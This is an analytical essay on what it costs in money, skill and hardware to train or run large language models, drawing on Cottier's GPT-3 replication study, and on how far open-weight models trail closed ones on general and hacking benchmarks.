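Cottier estimates that the core team had 25 people for GPT-3 and 11 for OPT-175B. He counted the people credited in each paper with building the model or testing its performance, and left out those who worked only on its social effects. The OPT paper has 19 authors, so the count depends on who is included, even for a documented project. An estimated 40% of the people on such teams (90% interval 15% to 60%) worked on infrastructure, which meant dividing the model, scaling it up and making training efficient.

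His minimum of two years' experience with billion-weight models is a total for the team, so four people with six months each would meet it. He estimates a core team of 10 for an average replication by May 2022, with a 90% interval of 4 to 20.

The lower end of that range is based on EleutherAI, where two people did most of the work on GPT-NeoX-20B. But that model was clearly weaker than GPT-3, so it is not obvious that a team of four could have replicated GPT-3. Sid Black, the main contributor to GPT-NeoX-20B, told Cottier that the group probably could have done so if CoreWeave had offered more chips. After reading Cottier's doubts, he put the chance at 40% to 50%.

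EleutherAI may have stopped at 20 billion weights partly by choice, since a group with a limited loan of chips may sensibly prefer a smaller model that it can finish. To that extent, the model's size is weak evidence of the limits of the group's skill. But EleutherAI had set out to replicate GPT-3, so its choice was probably constrained, and we cannot tell from this case how much of the constraint was a lack of chips and how much was a lack of people.

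Readers told Cottier that Meta's OPT-175B was much worse than GPT-3 in practice, despite similar test scores. He replied that if he were starting again, he probably would not count it as a successful replication. On that view, the estimate of 11 people for Meta describes a team that came close to replicating GPT-3, with a known method to follow and the support of a large company.

### How money substitutes for skill

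The Rethink Priorities study estimates that about four experienced people could have replicated GPT-3 with about $10 million of computing, but that only the top three to seven laboratories could have done it with $2 million. The range reflects Cottier's uncertainty about which laboratories belonged in the top group. He was over 80% confident that Google Research, DeepMind and OpenAI did, and gave Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Baidu each more than a 10% chance.

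The two budgets come from a simple model of a project's total computing cost:

*B* = *P* × *K* × *D* ÷ *U*

*P* is what the final run would cost at full rental price if the chips always ran at peak speed. For GPT-3 on A100 chips at $2.93 an hour, *P* is about $0.82 million. *K* is the ratio of the project's total computing, including experiments and failed runs, to that of the final run. *D* is the share of the full rental price that the developer pays, and *U* is utilisation. The table uses Cottier's illustrative values for three kinds of team.

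| | Leading laboratory | Well-funded start-up | Four experienced people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computing ÷ final run (*K*) | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Share of full price paid (*D*) | 30% | 35% | 63% |
| Utilisation (*U*) | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Total computing cost | $1.0 million | $2.9 million | $8.6 million |

Experts need fewer trial runs and keep the chips busier, which together make training about 4.2 times cheaper for the leading laboratory than for the small team. The remaining factor of 2.1 comes from *D*, which has little to do with skill. Cottier includes it because the best teams tend to work at companies that own data centres. If the same experts left and rented chips on the small team's terms, their cost would rise from $1.0 million to about $2.1 million.

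Cottier is about 70% confident in the model's broad implications and warns that utilisation does not actually rise in step with experience. EleutherAI's record is another reason for caution. It reached 38% utilisation on GPT-NeoX-20B and used only a third of its computing for preliminary work, so *K* was 1.5, lower than Cottier's figure for a leading laboratory. With those values and rented chips, the formula puts the cost of GPT-3 at about $2.1 million, a budget at which, according to the model, only the top laboratories would succeed.

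EleutherAI might not have done as well on a model nine times the size. Stella Biderman, another of its leading contributors, told Cottier that the group had already trained several smaller models, had talked at length to researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and "probably got a bit lucky". Even so, the gap in skill between the leading labs and a practised group of volunteers looks narrower than one would expect from their budgets.

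### Why salaries understate scarcity

Cottier estimates that computing cost 16 times as much as salaries, with a 90% interval of 3 to 81. Ten engineers on $150,000 a year cost $750,000 for a six-month project. But people with rare skills may refuse a contract shorter than a year or two, which would raise the salary bill to between $1.5 million and $3 million, comparable to the cost of OPT-175B's final training run.

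Skilled staff can also be hard to get even when their pay is a small part of the budget compared with the chips. A developer cannot train the model without them, and it cannot quickly develop more such staff, because people gain the required experience by training large models, which requires a large cluster. EleutherAI built up this experience in steps, using donated computing to train models with one to four billion weights, then one with six billion and then one with 20 billion.

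Errors are also expensive. According to Meta's logbook, idle machines cost $2,500 an hour. If the run was down for 41% to 48% of the time, the lost hours cost between $1.4 million and $1.8 million, about as much as Cottier's estimate of salaries for an entire project. No team could have avoided all of that loss, but an engineer who prevented a tenth of it would have saved Meta the equivalent of a year's pay in two months.

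Offers to the best-known researchers have since far exceeded ordinary salaries. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman runs a rival to Meta, and his claim concerned only a few leading researchers. A developer reproducing a two-year-old model does not need to outbid Meta for them.

### What published know-how saved

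OpenAI described GPT-3's design but not the software used to train it. Nvidia filled much of the gap with Megatron-LM, free code that divides a model among many chips. It began in 2019 as the code for a model with eight billion weights. By April 2021, Nvidia and its collaborators had shown how to combine different ways of dividing the work across thousands of chips. Meta, EleutherAI, the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs and the makers of BLOOM all built on Megatron-LM.

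A graduate student who had helped to replicate GPT-2 told the researcher Toby Shevlane that a high-school student could do the same with this code and enough money. Black, however, found Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, a similar tool from Microsoft, frustrating and slow to adapt, though he was glad to have them because Megatron-LM ran so fast.

Published code helps weaker teams most. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had released GPT-3's training code, EleutherAI would have finished GPT-NeoX-20B two months sooner (90% interval: one to six months), while Meta would have saved only two weeks. Meta had more engineers and more experience than EleutherAI, whose mostly part-time contributors had worked on their code for over a year. Two months is a modest share of that time, partly because every team has to adapt code to its own machines. The leading developers have their own private code, and Cottier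 is 90% confident that code published long after a model appears saves them a month at most.

Cottier's best guess is that published hyperparameters cut the total computing needed to replicate a model like GPT-3 by 8%, with a 90% interval of 1% to 20%. That would save a project like Meta's about $440,000. He estimates that finding good hyperparameters from scratch takes about 16% of the total, but a team without GPT-3's could have started from those of similar models. EleutherAI copied GPT-3's hyperparameters because it could not afford its own search. Cottier thinks this shortened its project by about two weeks.

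Data was a smaller obstacle. Cottier estimates that the lack of a large enough public dataset, and of code to prepare one, delayed EleutherAI by four weeks (90% interval: one to ten). The group built its own dataset, the Pile, without funding. Meta could then use parts of it, which may have saved more than a week. These time savings are guesses, and they overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total. But each is much shorter than the 23 months between GPT-3 and OPT-175B, which suggests that withheld code and settings explain little of Meta's delay.

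### Know-how since 2022

Other developers have since published some of what Meta's engineers had to work out during their run. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 (2024) covers the model's design, its learning-rate schedule, a way to cut costs by training with less precise arithmetic, and a way to overlap communication between chips with calculation. DeepSeek also reported that it never had to return to an earlier checkpoint because of a jump in the error. In its report on Kimi K2 (2025), Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, described a change to the rule for updating weights and said it had trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without such a jump.

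These are the developers' own accounts of successful runs, and neither company released its training text. Readers learn which settings worked but little about the failed experiments, even though much of the skill comes from them. Still, a team that adopts a stable method needs fewer people who can rescue an unstable run.

People also take their experience with them when they change employers. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, and DeepMind began scaling up its language models soon afterwards, though no public evidence shows how much his arrival contributed. Former OpenAI staff, including the first author of the GPT-3 paper, founded Anthropic in 2021. Two of the researchers behind Meta's LLaMA co-founded the French company Mistral in the spring of 2023, and by that September it had released an open-weight model. New companies like these start with far more than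 two years of collective experience, so a count of organisations that have trained large models understates how many could soon do so.

### Coding agents

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision, may now supply some of the missing skill. Anthropic has reported that its models could speed up a piece of model-training code about 3-fold in May 2025 and about 52-fold in April 2026.

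The 52-fold speed-up on that test overstates how much cheaper an agent could make a well-optimized training run. Meta's code already reached 47% of its chips' peak speed, so even perfect code would have been only about 2.1 times as fast on the same chips with the same number of operations. An agent can achieve a much larger gain only where the starting code wastes nearly all of the hardware's capacity or does unnecessary work. This is more likely to be true of a beginner's code than a leading laboratory's, so these agents may help followers more than leaders. Anyone with hosted access can use them without recruiting an engineer.

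Research is harder to delegate to AI agents than engineering. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases cannot establish a general rule, but they fit the distinction between carrying out a known plan and finding a new one. A follower who wants to copy an existing model mostly needs to be able to carry out a known plan.

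Speeding up code also suits an agent unusually well, because the agent can time each version and keep the fastest. Neither test involved keeping a thousand chips running for two months. During a run like that, an engineer has to decide whether to abandon it if it seems to be going wrong, and may not know for days whether the decision was right.

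## The cost of running a model once it exists

Somebody who downloads a finished model doesn't have to pay for a training run or decide whether to abandon one. But to run the model, they still need chips with enough memory to hold the weights, and somebody who can set them up.

### How many chips a model needs

The memory that a model's weights take up is

memory = *N* × *b*

where *N* is the number of weights and *b* is the number of bytes used to store each one. A byte is eight bits. GPT-3's 350 gigabytes, at 16 bits per weight, would fill 4.4 A100 chips of 80 gigabytes each. Developers can shrink the file by rounding each weight to fewer bits, at some cost in accuracy. At 4 bits the same weights take up 87.5 gigabytes and fit on a single newer chip, the H200.

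The largest open-weight models have grown faster than rounding their weights has shrunk them. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on its Kimi website in July 2026 and said it had 2.8 trillion weights. At 4 bits per weight, those would take up 1,400 gigabytes. The actual file is about 1,560 gigabytes, because the 4-bit format adds a scaling factor for each small group of weights and Moonshot kept some weights at higher precision. The table shows the fewest chips that could hold each model.

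| Chip | Memory per chip | GPT-3's size at 16 bits (350 GB) | Kimi K3 (1,560 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 80 GB | 5 | 20 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 3 | 12 |
| GB300 | 288 GB | 2 | 6 |

In practice users need more chips than this, because chips usually come in servers of eight and there must also be memory for the intermediate results for the text being processed. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a set-up guide for a free program that runs models, specifies at least eight GB300s, and several servers for real traffic. A user on the model-sharing site Hugging Face reported running Kimi K3 on 16 H200s. The weights took up 103 gigabytes of each chip's memory, and the memory set aside for intermediate results could hold about 309,000 tokens, shared among all users. Kimi K3 can in principle read a million tokens at once, so this setup could not have handled even one prompt of that length.

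*2.8-Trillion-Parameter AI Kimi K3 Released* (Raymond, 2026) puts the price of a suitable machine at 100 to 200 million yen, or roughly $0.7 million to $1.3 million at 150 yen to the dollar. Few individuals could pay that, but many companies and research institutes could. Moonshot's previous generation needed half as many chips, with Hugging Face's *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide* listing eight H200s as the smallest workable set-up. According to the cloud company Northflank, Moonshot recommends 64 chips or more for commercial service.

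### Why memory and computation have come apart

GPT-3 uses all its weights for every token. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which much of the network consists of alternative blocks of weights called experts. For each token, a small component called a router selects a few experts, 16 of 896 in Kimi K3. Mistral Large 4, which Mistral released for download in October 2026, uses four of its 128 experts and one more that is always active, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

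All the experts have to be in memory, because the next token may require any of them and fetching them from a disk would leave the chips idle. But the computation depends only on the active weights, with about two operations per weight for each token. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) gives 49 billion active weights for the preview version of Mistral Large 4, while news.at reports about 52 billion for the downloadable version. Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* gives 104 billion for Kimi K3.

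| | GPT-3 | Mistral Large 4 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 175 billion | 1 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Memory at 4 bits | 88 GB | 500 GB | 1,400 GB |
| Active weights | 175 billion | 49 billion | 104 billion |
| Operations per token | 350 billion | 98 billion | 208 billion |

Mistral Large 4 has nearly six times as many weights as GPT-3 but needs less than a third of the arithmetic for each token, because it uses only about 5% of its weights at a time. The whole model still has to fit in memory. This favours a company that serves thousands of people from the same machines, since it can spread the cost of that memory across all of them, while somebody who runs the model alone has to pay for all of it.

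Sharing a machine also saves money because requests can share memory reads. To produce a token, the chips have to read the active weights from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic when there is only one request. When a machine handles several requests together, it can read a weight once for all the requests that need it. The Hugging Face user measured 16.8 tokens a second for one request and 147 in total for 54 simultaneous requests. If each chip cost $3 an hour, a million tokens would cost about $790 with one request at a time and $91 with 54. The median wait for a reply roughly doubled, from 28 seconds to 60. Newer chips that handle Kimi K3's number format directly would be considerably cheaper per token, but a lone user would still pay for idle capacity.

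### Cottier's deployment estimates

Cottier worked out what it would cost in 2022 to use BLOOM, a downloadable model the size of GPT-3, for various purposes. The table gives the computing and staff costs from the Rethink Priorities study.

| Use | Computing | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million words in one day | $240 | One top graduate with three months to learn |
| Text equal to 1% of Twitter's volume, for a year | $160,000 | Ten people, $250,000 |
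| A coding assistant for a million developers, for a year | $2 million | 20 people, $500,000 |
| Largest viable deployment | $2.6 million | No estimate |

The $240 rents one server with eight A100s for 24 hours, which can produce 150 million words if it handles many requests at once. OpenAI would have charged about $4,000 for that many words from GPT-3. Together, the eight A100s can read about 16,000 gigabytes a second, enough to read BLOOM's weights about 45 times, and the server has to read the weights once for each token in a sequence. One person using the server for a single request at a time would therefore get at most 45 tokens a second, or about three million words a day, for the same $240. A propagandist who wants a huge number of unrelated posts can easily run enough requests at once to use the server's full capacity, but a researcher with one long problem can't.

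Cottier estimated that the largest viable deployment would cost 20% as much as developing the model, with a 90% interval of 10% to 68%. The evidence for this figure was thin. His two large scenarios together came to about 12%, and he raised the estimate because two industry sources claimed that inference made up 80% to 90% of the cost of machine learning.

In February 2023, after ChatGPT had shown how large a deployment could become, he changed his view and now thought that developers of the most successful commercial models used much more computing for deployment than for development. He based this partly on figures from Facebook, which devoted about 70% of its AI power capacity to inference, and from Google, where inference used about three-fifths of the energy for machine learning.

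Cottier nevertheless kept his view that training is the greater barrier. A developer must pay for nearly all of a training run before it has a usable model, whereas the owner of a finished model can start with one server and add more as money comes in. Mistral, for example, trained Large 4 on 4,000 chips for about two months, or roughly 5.8 million chip-hours, according to Franzen. news.at reports that the examples on the model card all use eight chips. Eight chips running continuously would take more than 80 years to match the training run's chip-hours.

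### When each task needs millions of tokens

Cottier's scenarios involve short pieces of text. Current models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and coding agents repeatedly read files, run programs and correct their mistakes. Mistral reports that Large 4 and its competitors averaged millions of tokens per task on one set of coding tasks.

This doesn't change the number of chips needed to hold a model, but it makes a small installation much less useful. At 16.8 tokens a second, the Hugging Face user's machine would need 16.5 hours to write a million tokens for a single agent. Keeping 1,000 agents busy at the rate measured with 54 simultaneous requests would take 19 such machines, or 304 chips. Running those chips for a year would use about 2.7 million chip-hours, nearly half as many as Mistral's training run. That share is well above Cottier's central figure of 20%,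 although Mistral used newer chips and the Hugging Face machine had not reached its maximum output.

Whether running a model is still cheaper than training one therefore depends on the scale of use. For someone who needs a single agent, running is cheaper by a wider margin than in 2022, because training runs have grown so much. For someone who wants the equivalent of a large workforce, the two costs can be comparable.

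### What a task costs

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, has published the costs of doing the same work with open and closed models. The longest tests in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* are simulated attacks on computer networks, in which a model may use up to 100 million tokens. AISI compared Anthropic's closed models Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 with the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

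| Closed and open model | 100-million-token run | Average task that both always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 and $46 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 and $1.19 | $12.50 and $0.28 |

These figures use the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open models through other companies, and it warns that real computing costs may differ. A price also reflects either a profit margin or a loss that the seller accepts to win customers.

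The last column leaves out tasks on which either model sometimes failed. If an attempt costs *c* dollars and succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the average cost of a success is *c*/*p*. At $1.19 a run, V4-Pro is therefore cheaper per success than Opus 4.5 at $85 a run, as long as it succeeds at least 1/71 as often. But the user has to be able to recognise a success, and a lower price doesn't help if the cheaper model can never do the task.

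An attacker who wanted 10,000 runs of this length would pay $850,000 with Opus, if Anthropic allowed it, or $11,900 with V4-Pro. If an open model were cheap enough and good enough for the attack, the cost of computing would not deter even a small criminal group.

### The falling price of an old capability

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) collects estimates of how quickly inference prices have fallen for a fixed level of performance. Stanford's AI Index found that the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance, and about 40-fold a year for mid-range tests.

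Cheaper hardware explains little of this. Hardware costs fall by about 30% a year, according to the Stanford figures, which alone would make inference only 1.4 times cheaper each year. Better software, price competition and smaller models that match older, larger ones presumably account for most of the rest.

If prices fall 9-fold a year, an $85 job would cost $9.40 a year later, and if they fall 40-fold it would cost about $2. Prices fell faster in AISI's comparison. V4-Pro performed about as well on AISI's shorter tasks as Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier, and it cost a forty-fifth as much on the tasks that both always solved. But V4-Pro did much worse on the long simulated attacks, so the price fell for only part of what Opus 4.5 could do.

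The price of using the *best* model does not necessarily fall. Anton Leicht's *Cut Off* (2026), an essay on access to AI, asserts that frontier capabilities have become more expensive month by month for years, but gives no figures. Prices per token don't clearly support this claim. OpenAI's 2022 price for GPT-3 was equivalent to $20 per million tokens, so 100 million tokens would have cost $2,000, compared with $85 for Opus. This comparison favors Opus, since much of an agent's total is text that it rereads, for which developers usually charge less. AISI also paid the same for Opus 4.5 as for its successor.

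People now spend more on some tasks than they did with GPT-3, because newer models can make use of more tokens. A page of text from GPT-3 cost about a cent and a half, and the model could not have made good use of 100 million tokens on a single problem. People now spend $85 on one attempt. Leicht's claim is more plausible as a claim about the cost of getting the most out of the best model than as one about the price of a token.

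### How hosts remove the hardware barrier

Most people who use an open-weight model never download it. A hosting company runs the model on its own chips and sells access by the token, just as a closed developer does. The host's customers need an account and a way to pay, and they share the machine with enough other people to keep it busy. In 2022, Cottier expected someone to offer such a service whenever a capable model's weights became public.

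Cailianshe's *Moonshot AI Fully Open-Sources Kimi K3* (2026) reports that several firms, including the American company Fireworks, announced support for Kimi K3 on the day of its release, and that Alibaba's cloud business would offer it too. A student who wanted to ask the model a few questions therefore didn't need to buy a machine costing around a million dollars.

The cost of running a model is still a barrier for people who can't let anyone else see what they are doing. A company that hosts a model can read requests, refuse customers and hand over records to the police. A criminal may prefer to rent bare servers and run the model privately, because a company that only rents out machines doesn't normally inspect the text its customers process. This takes more skill than using a hosted model and means paying for the servers even when they are idle. A hospital with confidential records faces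 the same choice.

Developers can also use licences to keep some control over hosts. Mistral's licence lets companies use Large 4 commercially, but according to news.at, anyone offering it as a service needs a separate agreement. Such terms bind established companies more effectively than people who are already breaking the law.

Gomes argues that cheap hosting leaves another kind of dependence, because a country without chips may still have to send its data abroad through a company it doesn't control. He cites a 2024 study by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, which found that only 39 countries had public cloud data centres and only 30 of those had centres that offered AI chips. A government that wants to keep its records in the country may be able to use only a smaller version of a downloadable model, one that runs on ordinary servers.

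### Whether scarce chips can shut users out

Leicht's main argument is that an AI developer may be unable to serve a customer even when both want the deal. A software company can sell another copy of a program at almost no cost, so it welcomes every customer, but an AI developer has to assign chips to each one. When it has no spare chips, it can take on a new customer only by serving somebody else less. He notes that Anthropic was so short of computing power in the spring of 2026 that it sought capacity from a data centre owned by its rival xAI.

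Under those conditions, Leicht expects developers to favour the customers who earn the most from each token, which puts poorer countries and less profitable firms at a disadvantage. Governments may add their own preferences, for example by giving American companies first claim on American computing. He therefore suggests that other countries offer cheap energy for data centres in exchange for guaranteed access.

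Open-weight developers also run short of hardware. Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions on 19 July 2026, days after it announced Kimi K3, because it lacked computing power, according to a headline in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. When Moonshot released the weights a week later, other companies could serve the customers it could not, but those companies have to compete for the same hardware as everyone else.

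Leicht concedes the main objection to his argument, that last year's capability becomes cheap. Suppose a firm can afford $2 for a job that costs $85 on today's best model. It would have to wait about a year if prices fall 40-fold a year, or about 20 months if they fall 9-fold a year. Leicht answers that a firm in a contest, such as the one between attackers and defenders of computer networks, needs the best model now. This answer doesn't apply to most routine work, which involves no such contest.

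Rationing so far also looks milder than a cut-off. A developer short of chips can raise its prices, set usage limits or slow its service, all of which leave customers with some access. Leicht partly accepts this, since he expects new models to reach everyone within a few months, but with too few tokens for many people to use them well. Scarcity would then mainly delay large-scale use, which needs the most tokens.

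### From access to effective use

Running a large model privately takes some skill, but far less than training one. Cottier estimated that about 5,000 people could have set up BLOOM on a rented server, with a 90% interval of 100 to 45,000. He assumed that a top computer science graduate would need up to three months. A reader replied that he had set up a model of 120 billion weights in about five hours for $10, and thought the estimate of 5,000 people was far too low.

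The Hugging Face user's account of Kimi K3 shows what the work involves. The first program he tried had a fault that loaded 130 gigabytes of weights onto each chip instead of the expected 98, leaving too little memory for anything else. With a second program, he had to specify each server's network connection and move some temporary files because 16 processes were overwriting one another's. He then published his scripts, so others with the same hardware could avoid most of these problems.

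Getting useful work out of the model takes further effort. According to vLLM's guide, Kimi K3 occasionally makes requests to outside tools in a format that its own software doesn't expect, so users should check each request and retry. An agent that runs for hours needs such checks, suitable tools and a way to tell whether it has succeeded. AISI, which tests models professionally, thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it made no special effort to tune its set-up to them.

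In Cottier's Twitter scenario, staff cost $250,000 and computing cost $160,000. His staffing figures were guesses, but the price of tokens has since fallen sharply relative to engineers' pay. Staff time is now likely to be the larger expense for a follower that can already use a good enough model through a hosting provider.

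## How far openly available models trail the frontier

Cheap hosting helps a follower only if somebody has released a model good enough for the job. Researchers usually judge how good released models are by comparing open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private.

### Measuring the lag

Suppose that a developer releases an open-weight model on date *D* and that the model scores *S* on some test. If *T*(*S*) is the first date on which a closed model with a score of at least *S* was available, then

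lag = *D* − *T*(*S*)

The score can come from one test, usually called a benchmark, or from an index that combines many. On the May 2026 version of Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores slightly lower at 150.0, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scores higher at 153.5. The lag between Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.6 is therefore 153 days, or about five months.

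The gap in score on a given day is a separate measure from the lag in time. On 20 April the best closed model on the index was GPT-5.4 Pro at 157.7, so Kimi K2.6 trailed by 6.1 points. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro and the gap rose to 7.8 points, although Kimi K2.6 still matched a model from the previous November. Using another index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier but scored 51 points against the best closed model's 60.

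A lag measured on release day also goes out of date. The engineer Sebastian Raschka keeps a tracker that scores models on one fixed version of an index. According to a Japanese news summary, HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1, the closed model it matched. By 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and the lag had grown to 93 days even though neither model had changed.

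Small differences in score can produce large differences in lag, because the best closed score rises in steps. TIME's *The Gap Between Open and Closed AI Models Might Be Shrinking* reported in 2024 that Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B took about 16 months to match GPT-4. Raschka's tracker gives the same model a lag of 71 days, measured from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o. Both figures can be right, since Llama was somewhat better than GPT-4 and about as good as GPT-4o. On the October 2025 version of its index, Epoch AI scored GPT-4 at about 126 and the other two models at about 128, so a score about two points lower would have lengthened Llama's lag from just over two months to about 16.

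### The published estimates

An Epoch AI study covered by TIME put open models about a year behind closed ones in late 2024. Epoch's later estimates are much lower. For January 2023 to October 2025, it found an average lag of 3.5 months, which its headline rounds down to three, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch drew one line through the best closed scores over time and another through the best open-weight scores, then averaged the horizontal distance, or time gap, between them. It treated an open model as having caught up if the difference in scores was not statistically significant, so DeepSeek-V2, with a score of 125, counted as matching GPT-4.

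Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months, or about eight index points, between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To test significance, it repeatedly drew random samples from the benchmark results and recalculated the index, counting the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model's score must be strictly higher than the closed model's, the average lag rises to six months.

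The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that the lag is growing. Four months is well inside the interval around the earlier figure, and the two averages weight the models differently. Index points are also not strictly comparable between versions, because Epoch recalculates old scores as new results come in. GPT-5 leads DeepSeek's May 2025 R1 model by 10.4 points in the October 2025 version, but by 7.8 points in the May 2026 version.

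The gap has also narrowed and then widened again. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* gives estimates by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, of the average difference in benchmark scores. Closed models led by 8 percentage points in January 2024, by 0.5 that August, and by almost nothing in February 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 came out. By July 2026 they led by 3.3 points.

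The estimated lag in hacking is somewhat longer than Epoch's general average. In July 2026 AISI put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. The 7-month figure comes from long simulated attacks, including one with 32 steps that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that attack, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step, then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it cannot tell whether a model stalls for lack of hacking skill or lack of persistence.

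Two other estimates fall in the same range. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research used 291 offensive hacking tasks to estimate that open models were about 5.7 months behind. According to the summary in *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on its hacking index, matched the scores closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. The index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

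A lag of about six months can mean a large difference in ability. Lyptus estimates that the length of hacking tasks models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so an open model 5.7 months behind the best closed model can handle tasks about half as long. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking ability of any open-weight model at its release, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

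Newer estimates have not settled whether open models are gaining. HeadTopics reports that most of the release-day lags in Raschka's tracker are between two and six months, with no obvious trend in the examples it lists: 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. Mozilla's September 2026 estimate is 4.4 months, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. The estimate uses data from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task can take a person before a model's success rate falls to 50%. Mozilla calculates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. However, Mozilla campaigns for open models, and the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the American lead over China may be widening.

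### Public and private tests

DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April 2026, shows how much the measured gap depends on the choice of tests. CAISI found that on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4-Pro looked about as capable as closed models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own tests, some of them private, it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

| Test of V4-Pro | Closed model it matched | Lag |
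|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks chosen by DeepSeek | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| CAISI's set of tests | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| AISI's long simulated attack | None as recent as Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

DeepSeek's technical paper puts its model about three to six months behind the frontier, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes.

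CAISI's method comes from the marking of school exams. It treats each model as a student with ability *θ* and each task as a question with difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the chance of success is

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*δ* − *θ*))

It then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, and rescales the abilities so that a 200-point increase triples the odds of solving a task. V4-Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are therefore about 12.5 times V4-Pro's, so it should solve 93% of the tasks that V4-Pro has an even chance of solving.

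The two models' results were much closer on some tests than on others. V4-Pro got 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a public science exam, against 96% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4-Pro got 44% against 78%. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it did not choose them because V4-Pro did badly on them.

In 2026, open models have reached a given score on private benchmarks roughly 8 to 10 months after closed models, compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones. The most likely explanation is that developers of open models tune their models more heavily to the public tests. They may train them on similar problems, or fail to remove the test questions from the training text. Epoch AI accepts that this probably makes its four-month estimate too low.

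Private tests have biases too. Testing a closed model usually requires sending the questions to its developer's servers. The abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, one of the private tests in CAISI's set, may have reached a few outside parties in this way or others. If closed developers have learned from exposed questions, their models' scores are too high and the lag looks longer than it is.

A combined score can also hide an important weakness. Two models with nearly the same average may differ dramatically on a single test, according to Interconnects, an AI newsletter. Its writer doubts that a popular index represents the true frontier, and expects open models to stay close behind mainly in coding. Programmers have published vast amounts of code for models to learn from, and a computer can check whether a program works.

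Performance in ordinary work is harder to measure than performance on any of these tests. The consultancy RedMonk instead considered when models became good enough to be useful in practice. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that, in RedMonk's view, closed models reached that point in November 2025 and open-weight models in April 2026, or July at the latest. That is a lag of five to eight months, though the estimate depends on what counts as good enough.

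### Effort, hosting and dates

Some testing errors make open models look worse than they are. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often use a host other than the developer, and that host's software may run the model slightly wrongly. To guard against this, CAISI ran V4-Pro on cloud chips with the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond. A hosting fault therefore probably does not explain the eight-month lag, although a short science exam might not reveal a fault that appears only when a model uses tools for hours.

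Software improvements after a model's release can also distort comparisons over time. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, tested open models with the hardware and versions of vLLM in use when each model came out. Testing an old model on newer software could credit it with abilities its first users did not get.

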